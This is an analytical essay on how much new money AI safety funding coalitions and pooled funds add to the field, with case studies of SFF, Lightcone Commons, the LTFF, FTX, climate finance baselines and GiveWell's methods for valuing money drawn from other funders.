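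Payor's research received almost the same amount in both years, but in 2026 nearly all of it came from Moskovitz. His case is like the training course in the example, where a new funder's money replaced an old funder's. METR is more like the laboratory, as it received nothing from Moskovitz but four times as much from Tallinn.

The pattern holds for larger groups of grantees. At least 29 of the projects that both men funded in 2026 had also received money from Tallinn in 2025. His support for them fell from about $13.1M to $8.4M, while Moskovitz gave them $15.5M. If 2025 is the baseline, Tallinn gave about 31 cents less for each dollar that Moskovitz gave. By contrast, his support for 15 projects that he funded alone in both years rose from about $8.0M to $9.7M.

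We would expect this if Moskovitz's money freed some of Tallinn's for other projects. However, last year's grant is a weak baseline for a single project, because the project's needs may have changed and SFF regularly changes its evaluators. METR might have received more from Tallinn anyway.

### Whether Moskovitz's money was new to the field

None of this shows what Moskovitz would have done with his $29.03M outside the round. He could have given the same money to AI safety through Coefficient Giving. A matching cut in Coefficient's giving would be very hard to detect, because $29M is less than 3% of what it expects to commit in 2026.

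Suppose Tallinn would have given his $34.10M in any case. If Moskovitz would otherwise have kept his money or spent it on other causes, the round's additionality ratio is

$29.03M / $63.13M ≈ 0.46

If he would have given all of it to other AI safety work, the ratio is zero. It is negative if Tallinn also cut his giving and the money he saved left the field.

If Coefficient lacked the staff to spend the money in 2026, the round could add money that year without adding any in the long run. The round would also give different people a say in where the money goes.

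Even if all of Moskovitz's money was new, some of it went to causes other than AI safety. The two funders gave about $1.36M to the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on ageing, and $111,000 to the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons uses much of the same technology as SFF. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz welcomed it as a neutral place for donors to coordinate, though he was about to become one of its evaluators. Habryka wanted to make applying and evaluating faster. SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who have won a speculation grant, but an evaluator can let others in. Habryka dropped this condition, and his evaluators don't have to review every application. They can also recommend groups that haven't applied.

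Donors can see all the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit money. They pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. This pays evaluators for being useful to donors, but also gives them a reason to attract as much money as they can.

Each donor submits a funding order, which lists the evaluators or projects it wants to fund and how much it wants each to have before moving to the next. If several donors want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to the money they bring to the round. Habryka's post *Lightcone Commons* gives an example in which one donor wants a project to have up to $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the other $50,000.

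The project receives the higher of the two amounts. Under the half-and-half rule that Habryka described in 2024, it would have received $125,000. The donor that favors the higher amount no longer has to compromise on the total, but it has to pay the difference.

Each donor's share of a project's cost depends on their budget for the round, not on their wealth or total giving. In the first list of funders, Tallinn had $10M and Moskovitz about $5M, so Tallinn would pay two thirds of a project they both wanted, although Moskovitz gives far more to the field overall. A donor could commit a small budget to the round and pay for their personal favourites separately, which would reduce their share of the projects everyone likes. Lightcone Commons calls the rule imperfect but good enough.

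Lightcone Commons tries to stop donors from gaining by moving last. If a donor changes its budget or funding order at the end of a round, the others can respond, and the round closes only when all of them approve. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who doesn't pay from future rounds. A donor can still skip a round and wait to see what the others fund. Habryka first planned a round every three months and now aims for one a month, which would shorten that wait.

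Projects that can't wait for the next round can get money from "direct grantors", people a funder trusts to make quick grants on their own. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the round then allocates it $50,000, the grantor's budget gets back $10,000 of that allocation and the project gets the other $40,000. The early grant is then an advance that doesn't increase the project's total, but if the round would have given the project nothing, the grant adds $10,000.

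### How much of the Lightcone money is new

In July 2026, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15M to $25M. The amounts on his tentative list of funders totaled at least $24.3M. The table sorts them by whether the money was probably new to AI safety.

| Funder | Amount first listed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M | Unknown |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M | Unknown |
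| Two anonymous donors | at least $5M | Unknown, possibly new |
| LTFF | about $2M | Moved |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2M | Moved |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $0.3M | Unknown |

The evidence doesn't justify classing any of these amounts as "probably new". The LTFF's money is the clearest case of a transfer, because the closing fund already held it for this kind of work. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which some of the LTFF's managers started in 2023, also exists to pay for AI safety work, but Manifund found no grant announcements on that fund's website. If the fund's $2M had been unused, the round may have caused it to be spent sooner.

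Tallinn's $10M came on top of SFF grants that had stayed level, so he was giving more than in 2025. But he might have made the same increase through another channel, in which case the $10M wasn't additional. Moskovitz, who planned to give $10M over the first year if the round went well, might also have given that money elsewhere. The two anonymous donors are the most likely source of new money, because a platform that finds and evaluates projects could attract wealthy people who have no staff of their own. However, these two may have already been funding AI safety for years.

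Tallinn's condition could also have brought in money. The other funders on the list had at least $14.3M between them, which was enough to meet it. Without Moskovitz's $5M pledge, that minimum would have been $9.3M, which was too little. If Tallinn would otherwise have kept the $10M out of AI safety, Moskovitz's pledge added $15M to the field. If Tallinn would have given the $10M through SFF anyway, the condition affected only the choice of projects.

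The expected total later grew to about $45M, and the names on the website don't show whether the increase came from new donors or from Tallinn and Moskovitz. If Tallinn's part was still $10M, the others were expected to give about $35M, far more than his condition required, so an extra dollar from a new donor would no longer have helped release his money.

Of the $45M, only the $4M from the two funds can confidently be classed as moved rather than new. The additionality ratio would be about 0.91 if the other $41M was new to AI safety, and zero if it would have reached the field anyway. Some of the money went to projects that are at most loosely connected to AI safety. For example, the prediction market company Manifold Markets announced on 1 November that the funders had collectively granted it $275,000.

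## What large and pooled funds do to independent giving

A large fund can reduce independent giving in three ways. Small donors may think it has filled the funding gap and give elsewhere. Organisations that win its grants may stop asking other people for money. Donors may also delegate, giving as much as before but letting the fund choose the grants.

An additionality ratio doesn't capture the effect of delegation, because delegation needn't change the field's total funding. If the five independent funders in the earlier example handed their money to a single fund with the same judgement, the chance that a good project gets funded would fall from 99% to 60%, and the chance that a harmful one does would fall from 41% to 10%. AI safety would receive as much money as before, but a good project that the fund misjudged would have no other funder to apply to.

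A fund may also choose grants better than its donors would. EA Funds argues this for its new Transformative AI Fund, saying that individuals mostly hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, and that these organisations tend to need extra money least. But when Linch appealed for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2023, he listed centralisation among the possible reasons not to give.

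That appeal also gives some evidence of how small donors respond to a funding gap. Donations far exceeded the forecast after EA Funds announced a shortage and a match, so donors may well give less when they think a fund has enough. However, Linch thought some recurring donors had merely given earlier than usual.

### Why the LTFF shrank

The LTFF grew quickly and then shrank just as quickly. Its 2020 spending figure comes from EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the 2022 figure from Linch, and the later figures from Manifund.

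| Year | LTFF grants |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.4M |
| 2022 | about $12M |
| 2025 | $1.2M |
| 2026, until it closed in August | $0.7M to $1.5M, depending on the source |

Manifund's summary figure of $5M to $6M a year through 2024 doesn't show the LTFF's peak. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports $12.16M paid out in 327 grants over a single reporting period. In 2025 the fund made only 20 grants. EA Funds' public database is missing some of the LTFF's older grants, but its 2025 data exactly matches a separate payout chart, so the drop isn't a recording error.

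Open Philanthropy's withdrawal accounts for only part of the drop. If the donors who supplied the other 60% of the LTFF's money in 2022 had kept giving at that rate, the fund would still have had roughly $7M a year.

Those donors were already giving less by 2023. EA Funds attributed this partly to falling technology stocks and cryptocurrencies, but it had also done little fundraising. Caleb Parikh, who ran it, had spent relatively little time on existing donors, and EA Funds estimated that it spent about 100 times as long evaluating and comparing grants as raising money. Open Philanthropy was paying EA Funds' entire operations budget at the time. This fits the idea that a large grant makes an organisation fundraise less, though Parikh might have put grantmaking first anyway.

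A shortage of donations is a less convincing explanation for 2025. The LTFF still had about $3.7M when it closed, three times what it had granted in all of 2025. Some of that money may have arrived late, but with that much left over, the fund probably lacked the time or willingness to make more grants.

The managers' own account supports this. In the closing announcement, EA Funds gives several reasons, which the fund's outgoing lead presents as his own view:

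- Other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical research, policy work, training and career changes, which few funders supported when the LTFF started in 2017.
- The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons.
- The lead thought that full-time grantmaking keeps people away from the practical work that gives them good ideas about what to fund.
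- Grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds.

The announcement explains why the managers left in 2026, but not why grants had already collapsed in 2025. Still, the same pressures could have built up over several years. As other programmes grew, their funders displaced some of the LTFF's spending by taking over work it used to pay for. The LTFF's managers could have spent the freed money on other projects, but much of it seems to have gone unspent.

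The legal risks also show a drawback of delegation. The outgoing lead wrote that he increasingly limited which grants he would consider to suit the organisation that housed the fund. Donors had chosen the LTFF for its managers' judgement, but the host's caution also affected where their money went. EA Funds says it is working to reduce this friction for the new fund.

The closure left some donors with a new decision. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, had relied on the LTFF since evaluating it in 2023. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the 2023 evaluation doesn't carry over to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team. It lists the new fund without recommending it, and expects to evaluate it in early 2027. A manager whom the donors didn't choose will spend about $0.9M that they gave to the LTFF. Giving What We Can considers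 it a good sign that the LTFF's managers gave up this money when they could have granted it themselves.

Small donors are also losing Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which Manifund says is closing. The fund had about 2,000 donors, judging by the title of the appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview's private funds require more than $100,000, and Lightcone Commons asks that donors have some real chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round. Someone with $1,000 can still give to the Transformative AI Fund or to projects on Manifund's platform.

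### What happened when FTX's money disappeared

If donors give less when a large funder arrives, they might give more when one leaves. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in February 2022. It had given roughly $32M to AI safety by August, and shut down in November when FTX went bankrupt. Ville and Jona estimate that grantees across all causes lost several hundred million dollars a year in funding that people had expected.

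The table shows the quantifiable increases from other funders in 2023. The SFF figure compares Ville and Jona's $18M for 2022 with the $33M for 2023 on SFF's own chart.

| Source | Extra money in 2023 |
|---|---|
| SFF | about $15M |
| Lightspeed Grants | $5M |
| Manifund's regranting programme | $2M |
| Foresight Institute's AI safety fund | $1M to $1.2M |

These add up to about $23M, or $18M without Lightspeed, whose main funder was Jaan Tallinn and whose grants SFF has sometimes included in its own figures. At its 2022 pace, the Future Fund would have given AI safety around $60M in a full year, so these funders replaced perhaps 30% to 40% of it. Even that estimate assumes none of them would have grown otherwise.

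Open Philanthropy is missing from the table because its plan to raise its giving from $650M to $700M in 2023 covered all causes. Stephen McAleese expected the main funders connected to effective altruism to spend about 30% less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. Ville and Jona thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's spending, but they agreed that total spending would probably fall.

Grantmakers' comments also suggest that other funders didn't replace all of FTX's money. For years they had told the researcher John Wentworth that they lacked good projects to fund, but by July 2023 he was hearing that they lacked money. However, the number of people seeking grants had also grown, so there could have been a shortage even if other funders had replaced all of FTX's money.

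In the standard model, a small group of donors would have made up around 90 cents of each lost dollar. The actual response was much weaker, but this is an imperfect test of the model for three reasons. The fall in cryptocurrencies and technology stocks also made other donors poorer. Open Philanthropy had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, so it couldn't expand quickly. And the Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so other donors had little time to cut their giving in response, and those who hadn't cut back had nothing to restore.

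The field later recovered. Commenters on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) noted that total grantmaking connected to effective altruism had fallen since 2022, but that the drop was in global health, while other areas were stable or growing. Not all of this growth should be credited to funders replacing FTX's money, because AI had advanced so much by then that they had reasons to give more regardless of FTX's collapse.

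FTX's collapse also removed an independent decision-maker. Parikh wrote that the collapse made both him and Open Philanthropy keener to build a grantmaker clearly independent of Open Philanthropy. This led to the 2023 attempt to separate the two organisations, but two years later the LTFF was making very few grants.

### Coefficient's offer to outside donors

Coefficient Giving says it can offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Marginal grants are the last ones Good Ventures would make, not its average ones.

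The earlier formula for displacement shows what this requires. If a dollar to Good Ventures' marginal grant is worth 1, a dollar to the outside donor's project is worth *r*, and *p* is the chance that Good Ventures would otherwise have paid for the project, the outside dollar is worth

(1 − *p*) × *r* + *p*

If Good Ventures would never fund the project, *p* is zero and the project must be two to five times as good as the marginal grant. If *p* is 50%, the project must be at least three times as good for an outside dollar to be worth two dollars of the marginal grant.

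The claim holds only if Good Ventures is turning down excellent projects for reasons other than their quality and other funders are leaving them unfunded too. This could be true of the policy groups that need money from other donors. Coefficient also admits to blind spots. It was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of it.

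Implicit matching lowers the bar. Where each outside dollar draws in a dollar that Good Ventures would otherwise have spent on its marginal grant, the outside dollar is worth

*r* + (*r* − 1) = 2*r* − 1

A project only 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant now gives a result of 2, and a project three times as good gives 5.

The claim has some outside support. Benjamin, an evaluator in SFF's 2024 round, estimated that groups in categories Good Ventures had stopped funding faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups, and guessed that they could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. These groups can't benefit from Good Ventures' matching, so the implied advantage for a donor is 1.5 to 3 times, somewhat below Coefficient's range. For groups that Good Ventures does fund, Benjamin expected outside donors to do only somewhat better than Good Ventures.

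Both estimates may be out of date. Benjamin thought other donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and funding has since grown a lot. But Good Ventures has grown too, and its marginal grant may be weaker than it was in 2025. The ratio could therefore stay high even if outside opportunities have worsened.

Coefficient also made its claim to donors it was trying to recruit, and it has not published the calculation behind the claim. It invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to contact it, though it also offers to connect them with pooled funds at Longview and AISTOF. According to Manifund, Coefficient appointed a managing director in October 2026 to expand its advisory work.

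In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $200M from donors other than Good Ventures, but that total covers all causes. AI safety's share could be much smaller, since 20 donors giving the $250,000 minimum would contribute only $5M a year.

If these donors follow Coefficient's recommendations, they add money and perhaps political credibility but few independent judgements, so they would do little to correct Coefficient's blind spots.

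### Whether several large funders would be better

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argues in Funding Anthropalypse (2026) that two organisations the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as big. He tests whether funding is too concentrated by asking if another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. He thinks many of Coefficient's grantees would fail this test.

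Lewars gives several reasons to worry about the field's reliance on Coefficient. A single programme officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think. If Coefficient overlooks a good project, there may be nobody else to fund it. A scandal or a loss of wealth could hurt the whole field, as FTX's collapse did even though FTX supplied only a small part of the field's money. One organisation is also unlikely to be good at assessing both $100,000 and $100M grants. Its preferences also influence which projects people propose.

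He also doubts that the existing funders can grow fast enough. GiveWell and Coefficient together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025. If neither can more than double its giving in a year, they could give at most about $2.8 billion in 2026, far less than the $37 billion or more that he thinks new AI wealth could bring to philanthropy.

Concentration in AI safety has already started to fall, at least on paper. One standard measure is the effective number of funders, which is the number of equally large funders that would be as concentrated as the real ones:

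1 / (sum of each funder's squared share of the money)

Applying this to Manifund's table gives about 1.8 funders for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. But the 2026 number relies on uncertain estimates for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. It also doesn't measure whether those funders would support the same grantees as Coefficient. For example, a policy group that criticises OpenAI could hardly rely on the OpenAI Foundation as its main funder.

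Lewars discloses a conflict of interest and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He runs an advisory firm that could benefit if donors set up new organisations, and he manages a global health fund that gives about $3M a year and that he wants to grow to between $50M and $100M. He also supports his case with Coefficient's claim of two to five times the cost-effectiveness, but his citing it adds no independent evidence for the claim.

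He accepts several objections. New foundations would compete for the few experienced grantmakers and probably make worse grants at first. If they all hired from the same circles, they might not add much diversity of opinion. They would lose economies of scale and have to spend time avoiding double funding.

The risk he takes most seriously is that several independent funders are more likely than one to support something harmful. He replies that there would probably be fewer than 15 funders of comparable size, and that a small group of professional funders who share information could restrain one another.

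The earlier example shows how much it matters whether funders compare notes. If each funder has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project and they decide separately, the chance that at least one approves it is 19% with two funders and 79% with 15. A second funder would also raise the chance that a good project is funded from 60% to 84%, so Lewars' case for a second Coefficient is much stronger than a case for fifteen. These figures overstate both effects because they assume that every funder considers every project and that their mistakes are independent.

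### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

Lewars imagines that each of Anthropic's co-founders might set up a foundation. By late 2026 there was little public evidence of such giving. Manifund's list, updated on 1 November, identifies no foundation or fund set up by Anthropic's founders or employees.

People from Anthropic may already be giving through existing organisations. Coefficient and Longview advise private donors, and Lightcone Commons initially listed two anonymous donors, any of whom could be from Anthropic. The Astralis Foundation, by contrast, refuses money from employees of major AI companies. When EA Funds closed the LTFF, it mentioned strong interest among funders in how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees, and said it regularly advised new funds. But it didn't name those funds or say where their money came from, so outsiders can't yet tell how much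 has gone to new funds and how much to existing ones.

Individual gifts sometimes come to light by chance. A commenter under Benjamin's post wrote that it had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so they could donate quickly. If they did donate the money, the post brought some giving forward and may have increased the total. But OpenAI is a different company, and one comment doesn't show how common such gifts are.

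Forecasts of giving from AI wealth are much larger than the recorded gifts. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. Even the lower figure is about 20 times what Manifund expects its listed funders to give to AI safety in 2026. The estimate covers all causes, though, and people may give less, or later, than they intend.

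Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175M to $1 billion, partly because it expected Good Ventures and other funders to give more in future. It described the increase as a one-off, and EA Funds thinks AI safety needs a similar surge. If Coefficient spends more now and cuts back when new donors arrive, the later cuts will look like displacement, even though it only gave its own money earlier.

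## Estimating how much of a joint fund is new money

An analyst can estimate a coalition's new money in five steps, starting from the headline figure. Each step involves guesswork, so it helps to carry a low and a high value through all of them.

Suppose three foundations, Alder, Birch and Cedar, announce another AI safety fund, worth $60M for a single year. They promise $50M in cash, and a cloud company adds computing credits with a list price of $10M.

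1. Remove in-kind and unpaid items. The analyst takes out the credits and values them separately. Cedar's board still has to approve $5M of its share, so the low estimate leaves that out too.
2. Remove double counts. Alder has given Birch between $2M and $5M to regrant, and both foundations include this money in their contributions.
3. Subtract each member's baseline. Without the fund, the members would still have given AI safety between $15M and $30M of the remaining money.
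4. Subtract displacement among outsiders. Other donors move between $1M and $6M to different causes because they think the field now has enough.
5. Add money crowded in. The fund persuades other donors to give up to $5M that they would otherwise have kept or spent on other causes.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | $60M | $60M |
| In-kind and unpaid items | −$15M | −$10M |
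| Double counts | −$5M | −$2M |
| Members' baselines | −$30M | −$15M |
| Displacement among outsiders | −$6M | −$1M |
| Money crowded in | $0 | +$5M |
| **New money** | **$4M** | **$37M** |

The additionality ratio is between 0.07 and 0.62. That range is very wide because it assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. The analyst can then square half the width of each step's range, add the squares and take the square root:

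√(2.5² + 1.5² + 7.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 8.8

The midpoint is $20.5M, so a more likely range is about $12M to $29M, or a ratio of 0.20 to 0.49. The baselines contribute 7.5², almost three quarters of the total under the root, so better information about them would help much more than better information about the other four steps.

The third step has to cover everything a member gives to the field. Suppose Alder would have given AI safety $15M without the fund. It now pays $20M into the fund and gives another $7M outside it, for a total of $27M. Alder has added $12M, and the other $8M of its contribution to the fund is money it moved from its own grants.

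In the fourth step, the analyst should account for how outsiders react to the announcement. A donor who reads about a $60M fund may assume that all of it is new. If most of it is money the members would have given anyway, outsiders could withdraw more than the members added, leaving the field with less money than before.

The fifth step needs the most scepticism. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, points out that the money a grant attracts from other funders may displace other gifts and would have had some other use. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging that donor. If a coalition claims that its $10M grant brought in $50M, the larger funder may have already planned to give the $50M and welcomed the extra $10M.

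### Four ways to choose a baseline

Suppose Alder gave AI safety $5M in 2023, $7M in 2024 and $10M in 2025. It joins a coalition in early 2026 and gives the field $22M that year. An analyst could choose any of four baselines.

| Baseline | Alder's giving in 2026 without the coalition | New money |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending | $10M | $12M |
| Alder's own trend | $14M | $8M |
| Growth of 80% at similar foundations outside the coalition | $18M | $4M |
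| Budget that Alder approved before the announcement | $20M | $2M |

Last year's spending is the easiest baseline to find, but in a growing field it greatly overstates how much new money a coalition brings in. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, for example, grew by $183M in 2025. If Coefficient had joined a coalition at the start of that year, the whole increase would have counted as new money from the coalition, even if joining had changed nothing.

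The error grows the longer the fund runs. The table shows the share of a member's giving that an analyst would wrongly count as new if the coalition had no effect and the analyst compared every year with the last year before the launch.

| Yearly growth without the coalition | One-year fund | Five-year fund |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 26% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 92% |

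When budgets shrink, comparing a donor's spending with the previous year's can understate how much new money it adds. According to Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), rich countries' aid fell by 9% in 2024, and the OECD expected it to fall by a further 9–17% in 2025. A donor that holds its spending steady in such a year appears to add nothing, although it might have made cuts without the coalition.

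Projecting a member's past giving forward accounts for steady growth, but the estimate depends on how the analyst extends the trend. Alder's giving grew by about 41% a year, or an average of $2.5M a year. Extending the percentage growth gives $14M, while extending the dollar growth gives $12.5M. Many funders have only a few years of AI safety grants, so one large grant can distort the trend. The projection also leaves out any news in 2026 that would have made Alder give more anyway.

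Similar foundations outside the coalition would have seen the same news, so the growth in their giving can serve as a baseline that accounts for it. Such foundations are hard to find, and Coefficient has no peer of its size. Foundations that join a coalition may also be the ones that already planned to expand, which would make the coalition look too effective. Outside foundations may also react to the coalition, and if they cut their giving because of it, the baseline is too low.

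A budget approved before the announcement is the best evidence of what a member intended to give. But foundations rarely publish such budgets, and a board that knows about the coming coalition may approve a larger budget because of it. Few boards also approve budgets five years ahead, so it is reasonable to use the approved budget for the first year and, for later years, a range based on the member's past giving and that of similar foundations.

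### The dispute over "new and additional" climate finance

In 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. They said the money would be "new and additional" but never agreed on a baseline it had to be additional to, and governments have argued about the figure for years.

*Baseline for trust*, from the environmental research institute IIED, described the fear that rich countries would relabel or divert existing aid, or deliver on older pledges, instead of providing new money. It proposed using projections of business-as-usual aid as a short-term baseline. *Keeping a Big Promise* compared eight possible baselines, and a United Nations committee later suggested nine definitions. One of these counts only money that arrives through new channels. By that test, everything in a new pooled fund would count as new, including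 a budget that a member had relabelled.

*New and additional climate finance contributed in 2018* (Hattle and Nordbo, 2021) applied two of the definitions to $30 billion that rich countries had reported as both aid and climate finance. One counts only what a country gives above 0.7% of its national income, an aid target that dates from 1970, and the other only what it gives above its total aid in 2009. *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion "New and Additional"?* (Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi, 2021) used a wider measure that includes export credits and private investment. The Center for Global Development's *How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?* looked at aid in 2021.

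| Analysis | Climate finance examined | Baseline | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattle and Nordbo | $30 billion in 2018 | 0.7% of national income | 5% |
| Hattle and Nordbo | $30 billion in 2018 | Aid in 2009 | 48% |
| Mitchell and colleagues | $78.9 billion in 2018 | All development finance in 2009 | At most 55% |
| Center for Global Development | $46 billion in 2021 | Aid in 2009 as a share of national income | 0% |
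| Center for Global Development | $46 billion in 2021 | Aid in 2009 in real dollars | At most about 90% |

The percentages for Hattle and Nordbo come from their country figures. Their text gives 6% and 46%.

The choice of baseline can change which donor appears to have given more new money. Germany reported $6.4 billion of climate aid in 2018. All of it was new compared with German aid in 2009, but only $65 million was above the 0.7% target. Norway reported $490 million, all of it above the target, but only $222 million was new compared with 2009, because Norway was already generous then.

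The 0.7% baseline tests whether a country kept an older promise. It doesn't estimate what the country would have done otherwise, since most donors have never reached 0.7%. A baseline in real dollars assumes that aid would have stopped growing in 2009. A baseline set at a constant share of national income assumes that aid would have grown with the economy, which seems a more natural guess. The same $46 billion is mostly new under the real-dollar baseline and not new at all under the constant-share baseline. The Center for Global Development remarks that it is easy to predict who will prefer each one.

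Mitchell and colleagues reasoned that new climate money can't exceed the increase in all development finance, because anything beyond that increase must have come from other purposes. Japan reported over $9 billion of climate finance in one category of aid, but its total aid in that category had hardly risen since 2009. The same limit applies to foundations. If a foundation's AI grants rise by $10M while its total grantmaking rises by $4M, at least $6M of the increase came from its other programmes and isn't new to philanthropy.

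The argument continued after countries first passed the $100 billion target in 2022. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that they passed it with public money alone in 2023 and 2024. In 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Gabbatiss's *Why the $300bn climate-finance goal is even less ambitious than it seems* (2024) reports that the goal's supporters presented this as a tripling.

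Three analyses allow a comparison of baselines for the new goal:

- Mitchell and Wickstead (2024), in *Baselines for the New Climate Goal*, projected the 2022 level forward using only economic growth and inflation. Their result was $222 billion, or about $217 billion after a correction that they describe in a closing note.
- Gabbatiss reports that commitments made before the deal would already have led to about $250 billion.
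- NRDC's *How to Deliver the New Climate Finance Goal* found that climate finance grew by 9.2% a year from 2013 to 2022. Reaching $300 billion requires only 7.6% a year, though NRDC cautions that the two rates aren't directly comparable.

| Baseline for 2035 | Amount | New part of the $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Level in 2022 | $116 billion | $184 billion (61%) |
| Economic growth and inflation | $217 billion | $83 billion (28%) |
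| Earlier commitments | $250 billion | $50 billion (17%) |
| Past growth rate | $364 billion | None |

The largest increase in the baseline of earlier commitments came from a pledge that development banks made in the first week of the summit that set the goal. If the banks made that pledge to help the negotiations succeed, the baseline includes part of the goal's own effect, and the $50 billion figure is too low. The same ambiguity arises when a foundation raises its budget a month before it joins a funding coalition.

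The new goal also allows developing countries to count their contributions. According to Gabbatiss, this could bring the total to $265 billion by 2030, although countries such as China already provide some of the money. Humanity AI likewise invites more funders to join. If a foundation with an established AI programme joins and counts its existing grants, the coalition's total will rise without any new money.

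### MacArthur's share of Humanity AI

If Humanity AI's ten founding members split the $500M equally, each would give $10M a year for five years. The MacArthur Foundation's first aligned grants total exactly $10M, which looks like one year's share. But its announcement doesn't give the grants' length. If they run for two years, that is $5M a year, half an equal share.

An equal share from MacArthur would be entirely new money only if its total giving on AI rose $10M a year above its baseline, which is already above zero. Sears and Castleberry write in *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered Future with AI* that MacArthur had funded work on AI's social effects for "the better part of a decade". Its technology programme adopted its first strategy for supporting this field in 2020.

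Several of the aligned grants resemble the programme's usual work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* lists journalism about AI's effects among the programme's aims, and AI's links to national security and geopolitics among its funding priorities. The grants to the Pulitzer Center ($1M), the AI Now Institute ($2M) and New America ($1M) fund work on these subjects. The programme also supports research and policy development on AI governance, which probably covers the $2M for Brookings. These four grants make up $6M of the $10M.

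The announcements don't include yearly totals for MacArthur's earlier AI grants, so they can't be used to compare its giving before and after October 2025, but they do allow rough bounds.

| What MacArthur would have done without Humanity AI | New money in the $10M |
|---|---|
| Made all these grants, or other AI grants of the same size | $0 |
| Made the four grants that resemble its existing programme | $4M |
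| Only continued its earlier support for the Pulitzer Center | Between $9M and $10M |

The middle row is an illustration, because a foundation can expand a programme without changing its subject. MacArthur may also have paid into the pooled fund, which would add an unknown amount to these figures.

MacArthur's plans outside the coalition make the baseline harder to judge. When it announced Humanity AI, it was also hiring a director for AI Opportunity, a new programme on AI, the economy and the workforce. The $1M grant to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth would fit that programme well. If MacArthur had decided to create AI Opportunity before agreeing to join the coalition, the programme's budget belongs in the baseline.

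MacArthur's grants database and tax filings could narrow the bounds. An analyst would add up its AI grants for each year since 2020, using one definition of an AI grant. The baseline would include payments MacArthur still owed under the 2023 initiative, since it had promised that money earlier. The result would still be provisional, because tax filings for 2026, the coalition's first full year, aren't due until 2027.

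A comparison with other foundations might also help. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which isn't among Humanity AI's founders, publishes its grants and their amounts, so an analyst could measure how quickly its AI giving grew. However, McGovern makes AI central to its grantmaking, while MacArthur funds many other causes, so McGovern's growth may be a poor guide to MacArthur's. The average growth in AI giving across several general foundations with small AI programmes would be a better guide.

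### Estimating from scenarios

When a member's budget is private, an analyst can list what the member might have done without the coalition and estimate the probability of each. GiveWell does this for other funders when it evaluates health programmes, such as malaria prevention in Sokoto and Togo.

Suppose Cedar puts $20M into a fund. Without the fund, Cedar might have given the field the same $20M, half of it, or nothing. The table shows three sets of guesses.

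| | Same $20M | $10M | Nothing | Expected new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 70% | 20% | 10% | $4M |
| Central estimate | 50% | 30% | 20% | $7M |
| High estimate | 30% | 40% | 30% | $10M |

In the central estimate, the expected new money is 0.3 × $10M + 0.2 × $20M = $7M. An expected value can be misleading for a single member, because in each of these scenarios Cedar adds $0, $10M or $20M. It is more useful when a coalition has many members whose decisions don't depend on one another.

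GiveWell also subtracts what crowded-in money would otherwise have achieved. In an invented example, a charity buys pills for $5,000, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 on distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money.

GiveWell has treated the government's money in three ways over the years:

| Period | Method | Cost per life saved |
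|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Count both costs in full: $10,000 / 1,000 | $10.00 |
| 2014–2016 | Count half of the government's cost: $7,500 / 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Since 2017 | Count only the charity's cost and subtract the 250 lives: $5,000 / 750 | $6.67 |

A charity that ignored the government's alternative would divide $5,000 by 1,000 lives and report a cost of $5 per life. A coalition makes the same mistake if it claims the full value of a partner's grant without asking what the partner would have funded instead.

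Guesses about what would be funded anyway can change an estimate a lot. In its 2017 analysis, GiveWell thought there was a 70% chance that a malaria drug programme would go unfunded without its recommended charity, but only a 40% chance that a bednet distribution would. Relative to counting everyone's costs equally, its adjustments multiplied the estimates by between 0.8 (for the bednet charity) and 2 (for a deworming charity).

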